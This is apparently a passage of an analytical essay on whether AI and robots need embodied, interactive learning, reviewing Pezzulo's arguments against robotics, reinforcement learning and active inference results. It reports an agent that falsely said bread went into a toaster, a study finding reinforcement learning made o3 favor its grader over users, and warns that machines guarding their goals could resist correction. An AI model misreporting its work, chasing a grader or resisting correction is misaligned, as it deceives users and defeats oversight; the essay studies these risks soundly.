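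When the model was given 100 positions, it relied more on the shape of the whole orbit, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. The R² for force fell to about 0.9, while the R² for the dimensions of the ellipse rose to about 0.998. This version also made better long-range predictions. Accurate prediction therefore does not guarantee that different models will converge, even when they learn from the same data.

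The model chose none of its data in either version, so passive training cannot explain why the first one failed. But Liu and colleagues limited the model to two positions because they knew Newton's laws. Animals may get similar help from evolution. In July 2026, Pezzulo and his coauthors noted that some of the brain's navigation circuits are active before an animal has explored anything, and that movement then aligns them with the world. A good starting design might therefore provide some of what Pezzulo credits to action.

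Planets are also an unusual case because nobody can push one to see what happens. Cups of different weights would make a fairer test. Researchers could train one model on recordings and another on its own handling of the cups, using the same design and amount of data for both. They could then change the gripper or fill the cups with sand. If the passive model adapted equally well, it would have learned a usable world model. If more recordings improved the passive model's predictions but not its handling of the cups after the change, prediction alone would not be enough.

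### Whether human data sets a ceiling

In August 2025, Pezzulo and his coauthors suggested that an AI system that learns only from human data may never know more than people do, however well it learns, because it cannot discover anything beyond its data without experimenting. They cited *Welcome to the era of experience* (2025), by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, for the idea that systems can go beyond human strategies by learning from their own experience.

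AI has since gone beyond what people knew in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is extremely hard. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

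Whether this counts against the ceiling depends on how the AI learned. If it had learned only from human writing, the proof would refute the idea, at least for mathematics. But OpenAI has trained its reasoning models by reinforcement learning since 2024, which is a form of interaction. Google DeepMind also used reinforcement learning to train an earlier system, AlphaProof, which tried to prove mathematical statements in Lean and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. A system trained this way creates new data by acting, much as Silver and Sutton recommend.

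However, this interaction does not involve a body. A proof checker has no weight or texture to feel, and a failed proof does not harm the system that wrote it. Pezzulo and his coauthors accept that systems without bodies can learn interactively, so such training fits their argument about the ceiling. It also lets a system get past the limits of human data without the senses or bodily needs on which they base understanding in animals.

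Mathematics is a favorable case for this kind of training. A checker quickly gives a clear answer, and a system can try again many times. Whether a proof is correct also follows from the axioms, without any new observation of the world. By contrast, somebody has to run a test to find out how hard a robot can grip a new kind of ceramic. Pezzulo and his coauthors made a related point in 2025, noting that methods that succeed in games are hard to extend to tasks without such clear measures of success.

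To test whether human data sets a ceiling in mathematics, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same human text, let only one practice against a checker, and give both the same number of attempts at unproved theorems. If the copy without practice also found important new proofs, human data would not set the ceiling that Pezzulo and his coauthors suggested. If only the copy with practice found them, the difference would be due to interaction. For robots, the equivalent evidence against a ceiling would be a passively trained machine that found a better way to handle cups than any person had shown it.

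## What follows for robots and AI agents

Developers are building robots and AI agents without waiting to learn whether there is a limit to what passive training can achieve. Pezzulo and colleagues described in *EMBO Reports* in August 2025 three routes developers could take: scale up passive training, let machines learn by interacting with the physical world, or let them learn by interacting with people as well.

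### The three routes

One advantage of scaling up passive training is that the engineering methods already exist. Developers can combine recordings from robots with different bodies, then add demonstrations, simulations and a little practice. Besides the possible ceiling, Pezzulo and his coauthors worry that such robots will struggle with noise and ambiguity absent from their training. People might then have to simplify their homes, factories and roads to suit the robots, as owners of robot vacuum cleaners already do when they pick cables off the floor.

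A robot that learns by interaction never runs out of data, because every attempt produces more, and it may find strategies that nobody has shown it. But practice in the physical world takes a lot of time, energy and computing power. A robot can attempt a task a million times overnight in a simulator, but not in a real kitchen. Motors also wear out, and commands take effect after a delay. Pezzulo and his coauthors doubt that today's techniques could handle these problems, even with more data and faster computers.

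Machines could learn with people, instead of getting all their data from them or exploring alone. The article compares this to soccer, where a player learns to pass to teammates who are ready to receive the ball. Similarly, a robot that practiced handing cups to people would learn how they reach for a cup and what annoys them. The hope is that the robot would come to share people's model of the world, including their norms. Researchers have hardly explored this approach, and nobody knows whether it would work.

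### Vision-language-action models

Most robot developers have started with passive training. They typically train a vision-language-action model first on text, then on images paired with text, so that it connects words with what a camera records, and finally on recordings of people steering robots. Each recording contains an instruction, camera images and the operator's movements, and the model learns to produce the same movements in the same situation.

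Pezzulo objects that this reverses the order in which children learn. In July 2026, Pezzulo and colleagues extended the point to communication. Babies use gaze, gestures and turn-taking before they use words, and adults still communicate partly through movement. The way someone hands over a cup can express gratitude or disappointment. A robot that learned from text first would have to add these nonverbal skills later.

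*ManiAgent* (2025) reports that a better language model improved a robot's handling of objects, which would be unlikely if the order were a serious handicap. In this system, a general-purpose AI model directs a simulated robot arm. The arm succeeded in 62.2% of attempts with the small model GPT-5-nano and 86.8% with the full GPT-5, compared with 55.7% for the vision-language-action model π0. However, π0 did better than the GPT-5 version at moving an eggplant from a sink to a basket, where the edge of the sink sometimes hid the eggplant.

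Harder tasks give Pezzulo's view more support. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) examined the failures of an AI agent that controlled robots directly in simulation. The agent itself caused fewer than half of them, and most of those occurred during physical contact with objects, in tasks such as hanging up mugs or inserting a plug. Once, the agent reported that it had lowered two slices of bread into a toaster when the bread had not gone down. The agent was also slow, and the language model's computation took up 93% of the total time on one benchmark. One would expect these failures from a system that learned about toasters more from text than from using them. But they could also have a simpler cause, since inserting a plug is difficult for any robot and there is far less data about touch than about words.

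Some of a robot's weaknesses may come from its model's design rather than a lack of experience. *ActiveArena* (2026) tested two models, both trained on the same 640 recordings, on real robots in eight tasks that required searching for an object, for example by opening a container. The vision-language-action model π0.5 succeeded in 23.8% of attempts, compared with 55.6% for a model that had a memory of what it had already seen.

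### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Since 2025, developers have increasingly followed passive training with practice. In *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (November 2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence described a vision-language-action model that learned from demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections by people who took over when it made mistakes. It learned to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled how much work the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate. The training combined parts of all three routes, although human corrections involve much less social interaction than Pezzulo has in mind.

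*RoboHarness-RL* (2026) measured the effect of practice more directly. A model with 9 billion parameters controlled simulated robots by calling fixed tools for perception and for planning movements. It first imitated a teacher and then practiced by reinforcement learning, without further demonstrations. Practice raised its success rate on one benchmark from 57.8% to 73.3%. On another, it practiced only in tidy scenes, but its success rate in randomly altered ones still rose from 26.4% to 38.0%.

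In the tidy scenes, practice made the model better at 19 of the 50 tasks and worse at nine. After practicing, it failed all five attempts to stack three blocks, although it had succeeded twice before. The tools that planned its movements did not change, so the model learned when to use them rather than how to move.

These results support Pezzulo's view that learning from one's own actions is valuable. They do not support starting with that kind of learning, because in both cases a short period of practice improved a system that had already learned from people. To test the order, researchers would have to give two robots the same text and the same practice, with one robot practicing before it learned from text and the other practicing after.

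### Goals in software agents

A machine without a body can also learn by interaction. The August 2025 article's example is a digital sports coach that predicts how its advice will affect an athlete's performance and learns from the results. The article is much more negative about passively trained models, which cannot choose what to read or direct their own learning and "have no intentions."

Developers now train many software agents by reinforcement learning, so that judgment might apply to them too. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would take. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, mostly on software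 tasks. An agent can hardly finish such a task without keeping to an objective through many steps and setbacks. If having an intention means choosing actions because they serve an objective, these agents have intentions.

The objective may also differ from the one a user has in mind. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another. Later versions chose the grader's preference more often, so reinforcement learning had changed whose preference the model followed when the two conflicted.

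This is evidence of goals, but leaves open whether the model needs anything. Developers supply its computing power whether or not it satisfies the grader. A low grade in training changes the model, but doesn't threaten its survival the way overheating threatens a mammal's. The agents also work on tasks that people set, so they would still score low on the kind of autonomy Pezzulo and Levin want to measure. The goals matter more for safety, though, because an agent that acts to satisfy its grader could deceive its users even if it had nothing at stake.

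### How active inference agents have performed

Reinforcement learning produced the agents above. Active inference has a much shorter record in machines. In 2016, Pezzulo co-wrote an early robotic study that simulated a seven-joint arm and gave it a complete model of its own body in advance. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (Lanillos, Meo and colleagues, 2021) describes later work. A humanoid robot reached for objects and tracked them with its head. A controller for an industrial arm adapted better than the manufacturer's own controller when researchers set gravity to Jupiter's strength.

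The survey also reported a problem like the one in the finger simulation, where a preference distorted the agent's belief. Many of these robots moved by believing they were already closer to their target than they were, so their estimates of their own position were wrong until they arrived. This also made faults harder to detect, because a new goal could produce the same kind of prediction error as a broken sensor.

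The most thorough recent test is *AXIOM* (2025), from the company VERSES. AXIOM divides a video game's image into objects and learns how they move and what happens when they meet. It adds a new element to its model when the existing ones explain an event badly, and it merges elements that turn out to be redundant. It chooses its moves by expected free energy, which rewards both points and information. The researchers gave it 10,000 steps in each of ten simple games that they had designed, and compared it with two strong reinforcement learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3. Average scores in six of the games were:

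| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without the information term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |

AXIOM beat both rivals in six of the ten games and tied with the better one in two. It came last in Drive and Cross, although the paper's text describes it as better or on par everywhere. It was far smaller than DreamerV3, with at most 1.6 million parameters compared with 420 million. But its designers had built in the assumption that the world consists of objects that move smoothly and sometimes collide, which suited these games.

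The last column of the table is awkward for Pezzulo. The information term makes an active inference agent curious, but AXIOM's average score rose without it in eight of the ten games, although often by less than the variation between runs. The researchers explain that curiosity drew the agent toward informative situations where it lost points. Curiosity should help more when rewards are rare. In one experiment that Lanillos and colleagues describe, a car had to rock back and forth to climb a hill and earned no reward until it reached the top. The curious agent succeeded on its first trial, while an agent that sought only reward usually failed to explore enough.

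Active inference has also worked on longer household tasks. *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated robot that tidied a house, moved groceries and set a table. A high-level model chose each next step, which became a preference for the models that controlled the body. If the robot failed to grasp an object, it tried from another direction. Overall, it succeeded 66.5% of the time, compared with 54.7% for the best competing method. However, the researchers had tuned its skills by hand, and it received the coordinates of every object and destination. The robot's success shows that active inference can control a complicated robot, but it had not learned its model of the world by acting.

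A physical robot has too many possible sequences of movements to score them all in practice, according to *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025). If a robot can make ten different movements at each step, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps and 10 billion of ten. The paper's method groups movements into broader actions and predicts only the slower changes that each action would cause.

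Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Active Inference*, conclude that active inference "has not delivered major practical gains" in advanced reinforcement learning. In their view, earlier attempts mostly rediscovered known methods of exploration. They report substantial gains from their own method, which combines active inference with reinforcement learning. But it doesn't use an explicit model of how actions change the world, the part of a world model that Pezzulo considers central. Even wide success with it would therefore be weak evidence that machines need the kind of model he describes.

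### Picking out what is relevant

A robot that fetches a cup should notice whether the cup is hot and whether a child is standing in the way, but ignore the color of the ceiling and the number of floor tiles. It cannot examine every fact to see whether it matters, because that would take too long. Philosophers call this the frame problem, or the problem of relevance.

Expected free energy ranks plans using the states and outcomes in the agent's model, so something has to determine what the model contains. Parr and Pezzulo chose the contents themselves for the T-shaped maze. *AXIOM* builds in the assumption that each object's behavior depends on the nearest other object, which works for a bouncing ball but not for a kitchen.

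Defenders of the theory reply that an agent's expectations already reflect what usually matters. The agent can also give more weight to signals it considers reliable and choose actions by their likely consequences. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that neither the latest account of this kind nor earlier ones explain how agents find what is relevant, and that no other theory in cognitive science does either. The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer a rival, but it counts against the claim that active inference explains all of cognition. In *Framing the Predictive Mind*, Reynolds (2024) draws on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of early AI, to suggest that parts of the problem are worse for theories that treat the mind as a predictor.

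The defenders' reply seems incomplete, because a robot can give more weight to a cup's temperature only if its model already includes temperature. Giving the robot needs would help somewhat, since thirst makes water relevant to an animal. But a need for charge would not lead the robot to look out for the child.

### Oversight and learning among people

Pezzulo and his coauthors acknowledge that their preferred kind of learning carries a safety risk, because a machine that learns for itself gives people "fewer opportunities for human oversight." Developers can filter a collection of videos before a robot learns from it, but they can't inspect experiences the robot has yet to choose. The machine might understand the world better than today's systems but be harder for people to understand, and it might pursue its goals by methods nobody can follow.

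Some of Pezzulo and Levin's advice to engineers would make this harder. Besides autonomy, they recommend building machines from parts that solve problems themselves, letting machines rebuild themselves as conditions change, and using physical limits to help with design. Goals would belong to the whole machine, and the parts would work out how to reach them. Their model is a salamander's tail, which slowly turns into a limb when surgeons graft it onto the animal's side, although no single cell represents a whole limb.

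Pezzulo and Levin note that such a system can go wrong when its parts stop serving the whole, as cells do in cancer. Robots avoid this for now because their parts have so little autonomy. They also accept that if a machine's program and hardware both kept changing, it would be unclear how to evaluate or control it. They propose testing machines as biologists test animals, by disturbing them, studying their failures and checking whether their abilities survive a change of conditions. In their October 2026 version, they mention that greater autonomy raises ethical questions but do not discuss them. Their advice that machines should protect their most important goals from change raises one such question, because a machine that did this well might also resist a developer trying to correct a mistake.

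As a possible answer, Pezzulo and his coauthors suggest in the August 2025 article that machines might share human norms from the outset if they developed their models through continuing interaction with people. They call this a hypothesis and accept that it might mean giving up some superhuman abilities. They also warn that a chatbot's fluency can make people wrongly believe it shares their understanding.

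Company alone may not be enough for a machine to come to share people's values. A cat can grow up in a human family without adopting its morals. In July 2026, Pezzulo and colleagues traced people's care for others to the systems that regulate the body and produce emotion, and suggested that robots might need something similar. The results of Højmark and colleagues also suggest that a machine that learns from people's reactions may learn to produce favorable reactions without sharing people's values. Pezzulo's proposal involves much richer contact than a grade, but nobody has shown that richer contact would prevent this.

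Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose avoiding the problem by building capable AI that is not an agent. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that develops theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts would track their uncertainty, as Pezzulo recommends, but the system would have no goals of its own.

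If Pezzulo was right in 2024 that genuine understanding requires testing through action, a Scientist AI would never have it, but it might not need it. It could suggest an experiment, such as gripping a new kind of cup at several strengths, and people could run it and report the results. That would be slower than letting a robot experiment freely, but people would see each experiment before it happened. Tasks such as carrying a cup would still require physical action, so robots would remain agents. Bengio and colleagues propose using the Scientist AI as a guard for these robots, which would estimate the risk of an action and block it if the risk was too high.
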